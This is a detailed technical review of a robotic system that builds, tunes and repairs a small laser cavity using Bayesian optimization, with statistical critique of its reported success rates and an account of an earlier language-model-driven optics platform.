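*Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) calls searching near good results exploitation and searching poorly known settings exploration. A method that only exploits can get stuck at a mediocre setting, while one that only explores wastes trials on settings unlikely to work.

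### Why the method suits this task

Frazier recommends Bayesian optimization when each trial is expensive or takes minutes or hours, there are fewer than about 20 controls, and measurements don't show which way to adjust them to improve the result. The method can also tolerate noisy measurements. In the laser build, aligning the in-coupler took 2.83 minutes, so if it needed the same 5.5 iterations as in the test, each one took about half a minute. At that speed, trying every combination of two knobs with 20 settings each would take more than three hours.

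The group also had the software minimize an easy quantity, the distance between two visible spots. This distance changes gradually as the knobs turn, whereas laser power is zero at almost every setting. Aligning one mirror at a time also helps, because its two knobs tilt the mirror in different directions and have largely separate effects. *Domain Knowledge Guided Bayesian Optimization For Autonomous Alignment Of Complex Scientific Instruments* (2026) reports that the standard method performs poorly when many controls depend strongly on one another, because common versions of the model treat each control as a separate axis.

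A simpler method might work as well here. The camera records both the distance and the direction between the two spots, so software could turn each knob once, measure how the secondary spot moves, and calculate the correction, much as spatial optimization does. With ideal knobs this would take three movements. Bayesian optimization is more useful as a general tool, since Choi and colleagues could use it again to improve the finished laser's beam, a task that has no such simple formula.

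Imperfect controls complicate both approaches. Saha, Charoensombutamon and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Experimental Optics with Sample Efficient Machine Learning Methods*, used six motorized controls to align a beam with a cavity. They found that the motors didn't always return to the same position when given the same setting. One cause was backlash, looseness that lets a motor turn slightly before the part it drives moves. Another was hysteresis, in which the final position depends on the direction of approach. Both can cause errors in a model that relies on the same setting always giving the same result. Positioning errors have less time to build up in a search of five or six steps than in one of several hundred, and the camera measures the actual position of the spots after each step.

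### Ten successes in ten trials

Choi and colleagues ran the angular test from ten different starting positions of the secondary beam. The routine brought the beams together every time, in an average of 5.5 ± 0.5 iterations. If the 0.5 is a standard deviation, nearly every run took five or six iterations. If it is the standard error of the average, the runs varied by about 1.6 iterations.

The group describes the beams as perfectly aligned afterward, citing the interference pattern on the camera. This pattern is good evidence that the beams overlap, but it appears even when a small angle remains between them. In the flat-mirror example, an in-coupler tilted by 0.015° would leave the spots about 0.16 mm apart. Light at 808 nanometers would then form bands about 1.5 mm apart, with narrower bands at larger angles. The paper gives no final distance or angle for the ten runs, so readers cannot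 tell from the success rate how much better than "good enough" the alignment was.

The rate itself is also less certain than "100 percent" suggests. If the routine really succeeded 90 percent of the time, it would still have a 35 percent chance of succeeding in ten trials out of ten, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. At a true rate of 80 percent the chance would be 11 percent. An exact 95 percent confidence interval includes every rate that would produce ten successes at least 2.5 percent of the time. Its lower limit is

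0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69,

so the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 69 to 100 percent. Another standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a slightly higher lower limit of 72 percent, as a table for ten-trial tests in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) shows.

More trials would narrow the range. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2 percent on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. By the same calculation, a laboratory would need 72 successes in a row to show a success rate of at least 95 percent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, gives a figure of about 100 trials to measure a success rate to within ten percentage points in the worst case, when the true rate is near 50 percent.

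These intervals assume that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which people will use the robot. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be related because they share a setup or an operator. The MIT runs started from different beam positions, but the secondary beam had to be visible on the camera each time. Ten successes under those conditions are little evidence of how the robot would perform with a different mirror mount, or with a mirror tilted so far that the secondary beam misses the camera.

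Counting successes also discards much of the information in each run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which researchers needed 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a difference between two robot controllers, but only 18 trials scored on a continuous scale. An obvious score for angular optimization would be the final distance between the spots. Even ten such distances would help another laboratory judge whether the routine is precise enough for its cavity.

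The reliability of each step matters more when an experiment requires several. The laser build uses spatial optimization and angular optimization twice each. If each of those four steps succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed in 66 percent of builds. At 69 percent per step, the figure would be 23 percent, and at 99 percent it would be 96 percent. A robot that can detect a failed step and repeat it would succeed more often.

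## The full demonstration: building a laser from scattered parts

Choi and colleagues' robot built a working laser from ten parts at random positions on the table, without human intervention. To do this, it ran each of its two alignment routines twice and made at least a dozen pick-and-place moves.

Only four of the ten parts belong to the laser itself: the lens that focuses the pump beam, the in-coupler, the crystal and the out-coupler. The robot uses the other six to align those four and check the result. These six are two beam detection cameras, a neutral density filter, a beam splitter, a band-pass filter and a beam block (an opaque part that stops the light). The pump laser is not one of the ten.

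### Finding the pump beam

The robot doesn't place the pump laser, so it has to locate the beam before it can put anything in its path. The arm picks up a beam detection camera and moves it to several points on the table. At each point, the arm shifts the camera until the beam is centered in the image, and the software records the position. A straight line fitted through these positions gives the beam's path.

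The user's layout gives the distances between parts, and the software converts them into positions along this line. Suppose the beam passes through the points (100, 200) and (400, 203), in millimeters. A part that belongs 200 mm beyond the first point goes at (300, 202). If the software had assumed the beam ran parallel to the edge of the table, it would have put the part at (300, 200), which is 2 mm off. In the bench tests, the lens never started more than 1.25 mm from its correct position.

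Measuring the beam with the arm also cancels some of the arm's errors. If the arm always ends up 1 mm to the left of where the software sends it, the measured path of the beam is off by the same 1 mm, so the parts still land on the beam. This works only for errors that stay the same across the table. Random errors remain, but they are small. If the arm measured two points 30 cm apart, and each was off by 0.1 mm in opposite directions, the calculated direction of the beam would be wrong by about 0.04°. Fitting a line through more points reduces this error.

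### The order of assembly

Choi and colleagues divide the build into 12 stages, counting the scattered parts as the first and the working laser as the last.

| Stage | What happens | How the robot aligns the part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user scatters ten parts on the table | |
| 2 | The arm places both cameras and the neutral density filter | Vision |
| 3 | The arm places the out-coupler | Spatial optimization |
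| 4 | The arm puts the beam block in front of the out-coupler | Vision |
| 5 | The arm places the beam splitter | Adjusts its position until the beam lands near the middle of the second camera |
| 6 | The arm removes the beam block | Angular optimization of the out-coupler |
| 7 | The arm swaps the beam splitter for the lens | Spatial optimization |
| 8 | The arm places the in-coupler | Vision |
| 9 | The fine-adjustment tool turns the in-coupler's knobs | Angular optimization |
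| 10 | The arm places the band-pass filter | Vision |
| 11 | The arm places the crystal | Vision, followed by fine tuning |
| 12 | The cavity produces laser light | |

The order matters because most stages depend on a measurement that a part added too early would spoil. The robot places the first camera before any lens or mirror to record where the undisturbed pump beam lands. This spot becomes the reference for the parts that follow, so the camera doesn't have to be perfectly centered. If the spot is 0.3 mm left of the sensor's center, the software aims for that point. The neutral density filter is also in place from the start, so the reference already includes any slight shift it causes.

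Next, the arm moves the out-coupler sideways until the spot is within one beam waist of the reference. If the lens were already in the beam, it could also shift the spot, and the software could not determine whether the lens or the out-coupler was off center.

Setting the out-coupler's angle takes three stages because the software needs an image of the pump beam without the mirror's reflection. While the block is in front of the out-coupler, the second camera receives only light directly from the pump laser. When the arm removes the block, the camera also receives the reflection, which the software isolates by subtracting the earlier image.

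The robot could have avoided the beam block by recording this image before it placed the out-coupler, but then the beam splitter would have been in the beam while the arm centered the mirror. A glass plate 3 mm thick, tilted at 45°, shifts a beam sideways by about 1 mm without changing its direction. A mirror centered on the shifted beam would be about 1 mm off once the plate was removed, but an angle set with the plate in place would still be correct. This would explain why Choi and colleagues center the mirror first and set its angle afterward, though they don't give this as their reason, and a cube-shaped beam splitter would cause almost no shift.

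The lens has to go in before the in-coupler is aligned because moving the lens afterward would tilt the pump beam away from the center line of the cavity. Spatial optimization centers the lens only from side to side, so its distance from the crystal depends on vision alone. Vision is accurate enough for this because an ideal 808-nanometer beam focused to a radius of 0.05 mm is only about 0.1 percent wider half a millimeter from the focus.

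The in-coupler is aligned to the out-coupler, so an error in the out-coupler's angle also affects the in-coupler's. If both mirrors are flat, angular optimization makes them parallel even when neither is quite square to the pump beam. The laser light then travels at a slight angle to the pump beam. With an error of 0.05° and mirrors 75 mm apart, the two beams separate by less than 0.07 mm between the mirrors, so they still overlap for most of the distance.

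The band-pass filter blocks the pump beam, so it can't go in until the mirrors are aligned. But it has to go in before the crystal, because a weak laser beam would be hard to see next to a strong pump beam. With the filter in front of it, the first camera should stay dark until the crystal emits light. The crystal goes in last because it absorbs the pump light that the robot needs for alignment, and because its faces would add reflections.

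### Evidence of laser light

Some of the crystal's ordinary glow has the right wavelength to pass through the filter, so a signal on the camera at this point doesn't prove that the device is a laser. The threshold that Choi and colleagues recorded is much stronger evidence.

As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 200 milliwatts and the laser converts a fifth of any pump power above that into output. At 100 milliwatts of pump power, the laser emits almost nothing. At 300 milliwatts it emits 20 milliwatts, and at 400 it emits 40, so raising the pump power by a third doubles the output. Pump light leaking through the filter would increase by only a third, and the crystal's ordinary glow by roughly a third, and neither would stay near zero before rising steeply.

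The higher-order modes that the camera recorded also suggest that the system was lasing. Light has to make many round trips between the mirrors to form these patterns, and a glow that spreads in all directions doesn't produce them.

The threshold and the patterns together are convincing evidence that the robot built a laser, but they don't show how good the laser is. Choi and colleagues don't compare its output with that of the same cavity aligned by an experienced person, which would be the obvious standard.

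### Tuning the beam

To show how the robot corrects a weak beam or a wrong mode, the group misaligned the cavity by turning one of the in-coupler's knobs, then had the robot tune the cavity in two steps.

In the first step, the arm turned the crystal 0.2° at a time, and the first camera took a picture at each angle. Laser light appeared at only two neighboring positions, 1.2° and 1.4°, and the beam was in a higher-order mode. Steps of 0.5° might have missed the light.

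The group attributes this narrow range to the misaligned mirror. That makes sense, because turning the crystal slightly barely moves the beam. If the crystal is 5 mm long with parallel faces, a 0.2° turn shifts the beam by less than 0.01 mm. A well-aligned cavity has gain to spare and should easily tolerate that shift, but a cavity close to its threshold can stop lasing after even a small additional loss.

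The steps are as small as the angular error the group measured when the 2025 platform placed parts. The arm can still make these steps reliably because it holds the crystal for the whole sweep, so it doesn't add a new gripping or releasing error each time. It releases the crystal only after it has found the best angle.

The sweep finds some light before the second step, Bayesian optimization, which can learn little from a series of zero readings. Finding that light with the four mirror knobs could take far more trials than sweeping the crystal, which needs only 16 pictures to cover 3°.

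In the second step, the fine-adjustment tool turned the knobs of the cavity mirrors, and Bayesian optimization searched for the settings with the highest value of

√I/M²,

where I is the intensity of the beam and M² is its beam quality factor. The score rises when the beam gets brighter and falls when its shape gets worse. The square root gives shape more weight, so halving M² improves the score as much as making the beam four times as intense.

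In a made-up example, one setting gives a nearly ideal beam with an intensity of 100 and an M² of 1.1, and another gives a brighter beam with an intensity of 196 and an M² of 2.

| Score | Nearly ideal beam | Brighter beam |
|---|---|---|
| √I/M² | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| I/M² | 91 | 98 |

Because of the square root, the software chooses the nearly ideal beam over the brighter one, which is in the wrong mode or a mixture of modes. A bad choice is still possible, but a beam with an M² of 3 would have to be more than nine times as intense as an ideal beam to be chosen instead.

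After the search, the cavity produced the fundamental mode. Choi and colleagues don't explain how they calculated M². A full measurement requires the beam's width at several distances, but they describe taking the images with a single camera. The software may have compared each spot with an ideal bell curve. They also don't say how they combined the values for different directions. The simplest higher-order mode has a different M² along each axis, so its score depends on whether the software uses the larger value or an average. An approximate M² is enough to guide a search if it ranks the beams in the right order, but it would not be enough to certify the quality of the finished laser.

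The paper describes one example of this tuning and gives no success rate. The example started with only one knob out of place, so it is weak evidence of how well the two steps would work if several parts were slightly off at once.

### What "autonomously" means

Choi and colleagues write that once a user has provided the layout, the system builds the cavity "without any human intervention". Chu likewise says the robot built and fine-tuned the laser autonomously. Both descriptions are fair from the scattering of the parts to the first laser light, but people had already made most of the important choices.

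They chose a pump laser, a crystal that absorbs its light, and mirrors whose curvature suits the length of the cavity. They mounted every part in its housing. The fine-adjustment tools are not among the ten parts that the robot picked up, so someone had probably clipped them to the mirror mounts beforehand. A user then supplied the layout and scattered the parts within the cameras' view and the arm's reach.

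The group also worked out the procedure. Nothing in the paper suggests that the software determined that the out-coupler should go in before the lens, or that a beam block would help isolate a reflection. People also chose the goals, of which Choi and colleagues list six: center the camera on the beam's path, line up the pump beam with the laser beam, align the lens with the pump beam, align the two mirrors, increase the laser signal, and select the mode.

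The software handles everything that depends on the actual positions of the parts. A set of programs that Chu calls a "software stack" identifies each part, plans how to pick it up and carries it to its place without hitting anything else. During alignment, the software calculates how far to move the lens, selects the next turn of each knob and stops when the measurement meets the target. These values cannot be set in advance because they depend on small errors that differ in every build.

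The robot therefore does the job of a technician who has a drawing, a box of suitable parts and a written procedure. Following the procedure is the slow part of building many experiments, and a person needs skill to do the alignment.

To move the out-coupler 5 mm farther away, a user might only have to change one distance in the layout, provided the mirrors still suited the longer cavity. A new experiment would need more than a new layout. To add a second crystal that converts the infrared beam to green light, for example, someone would have to choose the crystal and a different filter, decide when to insert them and define a new goal for the tuning. The two alignment routines would carry over, but the 12-stage procedure would have to change. Choi and colleagues describe their framework as suitable for "complex and arbitrary optical systems". The laser is a demanding test of its routines,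 but it is only one system.

The paper reports no language model in this build. The closest method to machine learning it describes is Bayesian optimization, which learns only from the trials in its own search. The 2025 platform, OptoMate, used a language model to turn a user's goal into a layout, according to *AI-Driven Robotics for Free-Space Optics* (2025). Choi and colleagues suggest that agentic AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks, could be added in the future, along with optical simulations and other data-driven methods.

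Such an addition could take over some of the work that people did here, including choosing the order of the stages. The alignment routines would make this easier, because a planner could call for "align the out-coupler" without working out each turn of a knob. But the routines could not fix every bad plan. If a plan put the band-pass filter in before the mirrors were aligned, for example, the pump beam would no longer reach the camera and angular optimization would have nothing to measure.

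The pump laser's power had to change for the group to record the threshold, but Choi and colleagues don't say whether the software or a person changed it. This doesn't affect the claim about assembly, since the group recorded the curve to check the finished laser.

### How long the build took

Choi and colleagues give times for only two of the stages: 2.6 minutes for centering the lens and 2.83 minutes for aligning the in-coupler. According to a Russian-language report from the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, *Робот самостоятельно собрал работающую лазерную установку и устранил возникшие неисправности* (2026), the robot carried out about 50 operations and assembled the working cavity in less than half an hour. The report links to MIT's announcement but doesn't explain what counts as an operation or whether the half hour includes measuring the pump beam and tuning the finished laser.

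The time is plausible. If the two stages that align the out-coupler took about as long as the two with published times, all four would take roughly 11 minutes, leaving 19 minutes for the pick-and-place moves. The build needs at least 12 of these moves, ten to place the parts and two to remove the beam block and the beam splitter, so each could take more than a minute and a half. The number of operations is also plausible if it includes the small movements that the arm and the tool make during alignment.

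The robot's half hour isn't directly comparable to the "days or months" that Soljačić gives for setting up an experiment by hand. His figure covers experiments of widely varying complexity, while the robot built a single cavity from parts that people had already chosen and mounted, following a procedure they had already worked out. A fair comparison would time an experienced person working with the same ten parts, layout and instructions, but Choi and colleagues don't report one. A skilled person might well finish as quickly as the robot, in which case the robot's main benefit would be freeing that person to do something else for half an hour.

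### How often a build succeeds

The group posted videos of two successful builds, which show that the robot can do the whole job and that the first success was not a fluke. But Choi and colleagues don't say how many builds they attempted or what fraction succeeded, although they give success rates for angular optimization and for each type of recovery after a disturbance.

The missing rate matters because even small risks add up over a long procedure. If each of the 12 pick-and-place moves succeeded 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would succeed in

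0.95¹² ≈ 0.54,

or 54 percent of builds. Including the four alignment steps at the same rate lowers this to 44 percent. At 99 percent per step, all 16 would succeed in 85 percent of builds. A robot that almost never makes a mistake in a single step can therefore still fail often enough that someone has to keep an eye on it.

In practice, the steps aren't independent, which can help or hurt. A lens placed half a millimeter off center isn't a failure, because spatial optimization corrects the error a moment later. But a poorly measured pump beam would make every later placement worse.

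Retrying failed steps would make an even bigger difference. If the robot could detect every failed step and repeat it once, with the same 95 percent chance each time, a step would fail only once in 400 times and all 12 moves would succeed in 97 percent of builds. Some failures are easy to detect, such as a misplaced mirror that leaves no spot on a camera. Others show up only at the end, when the crystal is in place but there is no laser light, and the cause could be the lens, either mirror or the crystal. A second attempt also doesn't help if the arm has knocked a part over or dropped it out of reach. Choi and colleagues don't describe what the system does when a stage of the build fails.

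Two successes alone are weak evidence about the success rate. Even if the group made only two attempts, an exact 95 percent confidence interval would run from 16 to 100 percent. If two of ten attempts worked, the interval would run from about 3 to 56 percent. There is no reason to assume the true record is that poor, since the alignment routine succeeded in all ten of its bench tests, but the videos don't rule it out.

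The group could test the robot's reliability with 20 builds, which would take ten hours at half an hour each, plus the time for the robot to take the laser apart between builds. If all 20 succeeded, the lower limit of the confidence interval for its success rate would be 83 percent. If some failed, the group could use a record of the stage at which each one stopped to decide whether to work on the gripper, the cameras or the alignment software.

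## Trials in which the setup was deliberately disturbed

Once the robot had built the laser, Choi and colleagues disturbed it to test whether the robot could get it working again. They displaced a lens in ten trials and turned the knobs on both cavity mirrors in ten others. The robot succeeded in 19 of the 20 trials, typically in about three minutes.

Choi and colleagues point out that such repairs are slow by hand partly because most laboratories keep no continuous record of where the parts were or how the system responded. Their software records the positions of the main parts and the beam quality while the laser is working.

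### A displaced lens

The group moved the lens that focuses the pump beam by about a centimeter, to imitate someone knocking it by accident. The robot then took these steps:

1. The camera on the arm measured the current positions of the lens, the in-coupler and the out-coupler.
2. The software compared them with the stored positions and identified the part that had moved.
3. The arm picked up that part and put it back at its stored position.
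4. If there was still no laser signal, the arm gripped the part, moved it and set it down at the same coordinates again, repeating this until the signal returned.

The last step works because the arm has a placement error, which Uddin and colleagues measured as ±0.5 mm on the 2025 platform. The arm aims for the same spot every time, but each attempt puts the lens somewhere slightly different, and eventually one is close enough.

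The robot restored the signal in all ten trials, in an average of 2.83 minutes. Four trials took a single placement, and the other six took an average of 2.7 ± 1.4 more each, or about 16 in total. The arm therefore succeeded in ten of about 26 placements, or 38 percent. Repeat attempts worked about as often as first ones, as expected if each placement is a matter of chance. If the ±0.5 mm is a standard deviation, the arm puts a lens within 0.26 mm of its target from side to side 40 percent of the time, so 0.26 mm is a rough estimate of how accurately the lens must be placed for this laser.

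If each attempt has a 40 percent chance of success, five in a row would all fail 8 percent of the time, and ten in a row only 0.6 percent. A routine that continues until it succeeds will therefore nearly always succeed, so the number of attempts is more informative here than the perfect score. Choi and colleagues mention no limit on attempts. Without one, the arm would keep moving the lens indefinitely if something other than the lens had stopped the laser.

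Spatial optimization, which centered the lens during the build, would be less random. But it requires the camera to detect the pump beam, and in the finished laser the crystal and the band-pass filter keep that beam from reaching the camera. The robot would have to remove both parts and put them back, so trying the lens a few more times is probably quicker.

The return of the signal is also a fairly lenient test of recovery. Choi and colleagues don't report the laser's power or mode after these ten recoveries, and a lens 0.2 mm off center could leave the beam weak or in a higher-order mode. The robot could then tune the cavity as it did after the build, but recovery would take longer.

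A centimeter is about 20 times the arm's placement error, so the displaced part was easy to identify. A part nudged by 0.4 mm could be harder to identify, because the nudge might stop the laser without standing out from the errors in the measured positions. The crystal is not among the three parts that the camera checks, so the procedure as described would miss a displaced crystal.

### Misaligned mirrors

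For the second experiment, the group turned all four knobs on the cavity mirrors by random amounts between 30° and 60°, in random directions, which left the laser with no detectable signal. On the typical mount described earlier, turns of that size tilt a mirror by only 0.03° to 0.06° about each axis. In the hypothetical 75 mm cavity, such tilts could shift the center line by up to 0.17 mm along one axis, slightly more than the radius of the laser beam.

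The robot searched for better knob settings with Bayesian optimization, the trial-by-trial method it also used during the build. It tried to maximize I/M², the beam's intensity divided by its beam quality factor, and stopped when this score reached 90 percent of its value before the disturbance.

If the original beam had an intensity of 100 and an M² of 1.1, its score would be 91, and the search would stop at 90 percent of that, or 82. A beam could qualify with the same shape and 10 percent less intensity, or with the same intensity and an M² of up to 1.22. Choi and colleagues chose 90 percent because the original setting might already have been the best one possible. If the software had to reach the full 91, a small measurement error could keep it searching forever.

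The loss doesn't have to build up over repeated recoveries if the software always compares the beam with the original. If it used the latest recovered beam as the reference instead, five recoveries at 90 percent each could reduce the score to 59 percent.

This score lacks the square root that the group used when tuning the laser after the build, so a bright beam of the wrong shape is more likely to pass. That may rarely matter, since a misaligned cavity is unlikely to produce a beam much more intense than a well-tuned one. In the example Choi and colleagues illustrate, the beam regained its single round spot and came close to its original intensity.

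The robot recovered the laser in nine of ten trials, in an average of 12 ± 9 iterations and 3.05 minutes. The exact method used for the bench tests gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 55 to 99.7 percent for the success rate, so the routine could fail almost never or nearly half the time. A difference of one trial in ten could easily be chance, so the result gives no reason to think that mirrors are harder to recover than a lens.

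Choi and colleagues don't explain the one failure. The robot may have found no laser light, or it may have found a beam that never reached the 90 percent mark. The difference matters because a user could continue many experiments at 80 percent of the original score, but none without a beam.

### Recovery times compared with the build

Both recoveries took slightly longer than the steps of the original build with which the group compares them.

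| | Displaced lens | Misaligned mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Successful recoveries | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 69 to 100 percent | 55 to 99.7 percent |
| Average recovery time | 2.83 minutes | 3.05 minutes |
| Matching step of the build | Centering the lens, 2.6 minutes | Aligning the in-coupler, 2.83 minutes |

The differences are only 9 percent for the lens and 8 percent for the mirrors. The mirror recovery compares even better than the table shows, because the robot had to adjust four knobs on two mirrors, while the matching step involved two knobs on one mirror. Taking the laser apart and rebuilding it would be much slower, since the build took just under half an hour, according to NEWSru.co.il.

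As with the build, the group doesn't report how long a person takes to do the same job. Someone who saw a lens out of place could slide it back while watching the laser's power, and might need less than three minutes.

### Why the number of iterations varied

The bench test of angular optimization took 5.5 ± 0.5 iterations, but in the mirror recovery the spread was three-quarters of the average, so some runs must have finished in a few iterations while others probably took more than 20.

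The likely reason is that the recovery started with no signal to guide it. The finished laser gives a reading of zero until it starts to lase, so the search is little better than guessing until then, whereas the bench test had two visible spots to compare from the first trial onward.

Guessing produces this kind of spread. Suppose each guess has a one in ten chance of producing laser light. The robot would need ten guesses on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If it then took two more iterations to reach the 90 percent mark, the total would be 12 ± 9.5, very close to the measured result. These numbers are only illustrative, but the group could check the explanation by reporting the iteration at which light first appeared in each run.

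The knobs also affect one another. Tilting one cavity mirror moves the center line, and tilting the other can partly move it back, so the best setting for one knob depends on the others. As a result, more combinations of settings produce light, which helps a blind search, but the results are harder for the software to model.

Because of this spread, the average is a poor guide to how long an interruption will last. Twelve iterations in 3.05 minutes is about 15 seconds each, so a run of 30 would take about seven and a half minutes.

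Recovering from larger disturbances could take far longer. If each of the four knobs might have turned twice as far, there would be 2⁴ = 16 times as many combinations to search. In the guessing example, the chance of finding light would fall from one in ten to one in 160, and the average search would last 40 minutes. A sensible approach would be to try to recover another signal first, as the robot did during the build by aligning the mirrors with the pump beam, but in the finished laser this would require removing several parts.

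### Disturbances the group did not test

Choi and colleagues describe the knob trials as simulated drift, but they turned the knobs once and then left them alone, whereas real thermal drift is gradual. If one side of a plastic housing 5 cm tall is 2°C warmer than the other, the warmer side expands by about 0.007 mm, which could tilt a mirror by roughly 0.007°. The laser would dim slightly rather than go out. This is easier to correct in one respect, because the software still has a signal to follow and could make small adjustments before the light disappears. But it would need a rule for when to adjust the mirrors, and it could adjust them when they weren't the cause of the dimming. If the pump laser lost power as it warmed up, the output would also fall, and turning the knobs would not restore it.

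Vibration is too fast for either recovery routine. Dylan Temples, who works on the atom experiment MAGIS-100, told Fermilab that even small vibrations or strain in a table could seriously affect the results. A mirror that shakes 30 times a second would do so about 450 times during one 15-second iteration. Laboratories isolate the table or use small, fast actuators to deal with vibration, and the robot would need the same equipment.

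The trials also tested the two kinds of damage separately, but a person who bumps into a table may move the lens and tilt a mirror at the same time. The robot would detect that the lens had moved and put it back, then find no laser light because the mirror was still out of line. It would keep re-placing a lens that might already be in the right position, unless the software checked for a second fault after a few failed attempts.

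A single displaced cavity mirror would pose a similar problem. If the arm put the mirror back with its usual error of 0.2°, the robot would have to turn a knob on the example mount by 200° to correct it, more than three times the largest turn in the knob trials. NEWSru.co.il writes that the researchers shifted individual parts, but Choi and colleagues report displacement trials only for the lens, whose exact angle hardly matters.

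Some faults have nothing to do with alignment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that tiny flaws and contaminants on the optics of its National Ignition Facility can absorb laser light and start damage that eventually worsens a part's performance. The facility's pulses are vastly more energetic than the MIT laser's, so the same damage is unlikely there, but dust can still absorb or scatter enough light to stop a small laser. In the hypothetical cavity described at the start, if dust raised the losses other than those at the out-coupler from 1 to 3 percent, the amplification the crystal must provide on each round trip would rise from a factor of 1.063 to 1.085. A crystal that managed only 1.07 would stop lasing even with perfect alignment, and someone would have to clean or replace the dirty part.

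### The claim of long-term operation

The evidence better supports Choi and colleagues' description of the trials as "proof-of-concept experiments" than their conclusion that the platform enables "robust long-term operation without human intervention". If the average times cover all 20 trials, the recoveries took about one hour in total. The group doesn't report leaving the laser to run for days, which would also test whether grippers wear out, software crashes or a dropped part stops the system. The University of Toronto's AI and automation lab says that brittle handling and unexpected failures still prevent robotic laboratories from running fully autonomously around the clock.

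Chu writes that the system can stabilize beams automatically "in response to physical disturbances". This is accurate if "stabilize" means the robot restores a beam after an interruption. In optics, though, the word often means holding a beam steady while an experiment runs, which the group's trials didn't test.

The success rate would also have to be higher for a robot working alone. If the laser went out once a day and each recovery had a 90 percent chance of working, the robot would have a 48 percent chance of getting through a week without help and a 4 percent chance of getting through a 30-day month. At 99 percent per recovery, those chances would be 93 and 74 percent. Showing that the rate is at least 99 percent would take 367 successes in a row, by the method used for the confidence intervals above. At three minutes each, the trials would take less than a day, and the fine-adjustment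 tools could themselves misalign the mirrors between trials.

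## Earlier experiments: robot-run measurements and layouts designed by language models

The MIT group's main evidence that its robots can take measurements as well as build setups comes from the 2025 platform. A user typed a request, a language model turned it into a layout, a second model wrote the code for the robotic arm, and the arm built the setup. The arm also carried out five kinds of measurement.

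### Two builds and the tool that the arm carried

One of the platform's two builds was a Michelson interferometer, in which a beam splitter sends half of a laser beam to each of two mirrors. The mirrors return the light to the beam splitter, where the halves recombine and travel to a camera. The halves brighten each other where their waves are in step and cancel where they are out of step. With red light, moving one mirror by about 0.16 micrometers turns a bright spot dark, so scientists use the instrument to measure tiny changes in distance.

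Uddin and colleagues specified the direction of the incoming beam, and the language model supplied the rest of the layout. The arm placed two mirrors, a beam splitter and a camera. To align the mirrors, the robot blocked the light from each in turn and centered the other's beam on the camera. With both paths open, the camera recorded a stable interference pattern.

As with angular optimization, such a pattern can appear even when the beams meet at a slight angle. At 0.1°, red light would form stripes about 0.36 mm apart. The group doesn't report the stripe spacing, which would have been an easy way to measure the alignment.

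The other build cleaned up an uneven beam. One lens focuses the beam to a point, a pinhole there blocks light that doesn't focus cleanly, and a second lens makes the beam parallel again. Opticians call this arrangement a 4f system because it is four focal lengths long when the lenses are identical. The camera recorded the beam before and after.

The pinhole is the hardest part to position. A lens with a focal length of 100 mm focuses a red beam 0.5 mm in radius to a spot about 0.04 mm in radius. A pinhole that fits this spot closely is much smaller than the arm's placement error of 0.5 mm. A pinhole a millimeter wide would be easy to align with the beam but would clean it far less. The article's main text gives neither the size of the pinhole nor the method the robot used to center it.

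The arm adjusted the interferometer's mirrors with the older fine-adjustment tool, which it had to carry to each mount. The tool had two motors that turned Allen keys, with a small camera and a ring of lights between them. A marker on the side of each housing guided the arm to the knobs. The keys rotated as they moved forward, which helped them slip into the sockets even when slightly off center. After an adjustment, the motors turned back a little to free the keys.

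This worked more than 80 percent of the time, according to Uddin and colleagues. That rate is low for a step the robot has to repeat, because at exactly 80 percent, the arm would get through ten visits to a mount without a failure only 11 percent of the time. The platform also could not recover from a serious failure, such as a dropped part. The newer tool stays clipped to the mount, which avoids the repeated insertions.

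### Five measurements

**Beam direction.** The arm tracked the laser beam with a camera, as the 2026 system did to find its pump beam. Uddin and colleagues report that the beam's average angles to the laboratory's three axes were 88.16°, 89.16° and 2.03° over 230 measurements, with an uncertainty of about 0.05°. An error of 0.05° would put a part 30 cm down the beam about 0.26 mm off to the side.

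The uncertainty probably describes the scatter of single measurements. If it described the average of all 230, single measurements would scatter by 0.05° × √230, or about 0.76°, which is implausibly poor for this arm. Either way, it does not include errors that all the measurements share. If the arm's axes were turned by 0.1° relative to the table, every result would be off by that amount.

**Beam quality.** The group then made the full measurement of M² that a single picture cannot provide. The arm set down a camera and moved a lens along the beam, and the camera recorded the spot at several distances. From these images the software calculated the beam matrix, a table of 16 numbers that describes the beam's width, its spread and how the two are related in each direction. If B is this matrix, then

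M² = (4π/λ) × (det B)^(1/4),

where det B, the determinant, is a single number calculated from all 16 entries. The result was 1.07 ± 0.03. The rounded matrix that the group published gives about 1.05 by the same formula, which agrees within the rounding.

The matrix also shows that the beam was an oval about 1.7 times as long as it was wide, lying at roughly 45° to the two axes. Using only the entries for one axis, instead of the full matrix, would therefore give an M² of about 1.2 and make the beam seem worse than it was.

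The 3 percent uncertainty is lower than the 5 percent that Uddin and colleagues cite for many commercial instruments. The measured value is also plausible, since the wavelength is that of the common helium-neon laser, whose beam is usually close to ideal. But the group doesn't report measuring the same beam with a commercial instrument, which would have tested the robot's accuracy directly.

**Polarization.** The electric field of a light wave can vibrate along a line, rotate in a circle or trace an ellipse. A camera records only brightness, so the robot had to turn differences in polarization into differences in brightness. It set up a polarizer and a camera behind a film that changes the light's polarization by different amounts at different points. The arm then held a quarter-wave plate in the beam and rotated it while the camera took pictures. A quarter-wave plate converts linear polarization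 to circular and back.

At each pixel, the brightness I depends on the plate's angle θ:

I = ½(S₀ + S₁cos²2θ + S₂ sin 2θ cos 2θ + S₃ sin 2θ).

The four unknowns are the Stokes parameters. S₀ is the total brightness. S₁ is the difference in brightness between horizontal and vertical polarization, S₂ between the two diagonal polarizations, and S₃ between the two directions of circular polarization. Horizontally polarized light with S₀ = S₁ = 1 gives a brightness of 1 at 0° and 0.5 at 45°. Circularly polarized light with S₀ = S₃ = 1 gives 0.5 at 0°, 1 at 45° and 0 at 135°. The software fitted the formula to the whole series of pictures to produce a map with a polarization ellipse at every point.

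An arm is precise enough for this job, because turning the plate 0.2° too far changes I by at most about 0.5 percent of the total brightness, S₀. But Uddin and colleagues give no error for the finished map and don't compare it with one made by another method.

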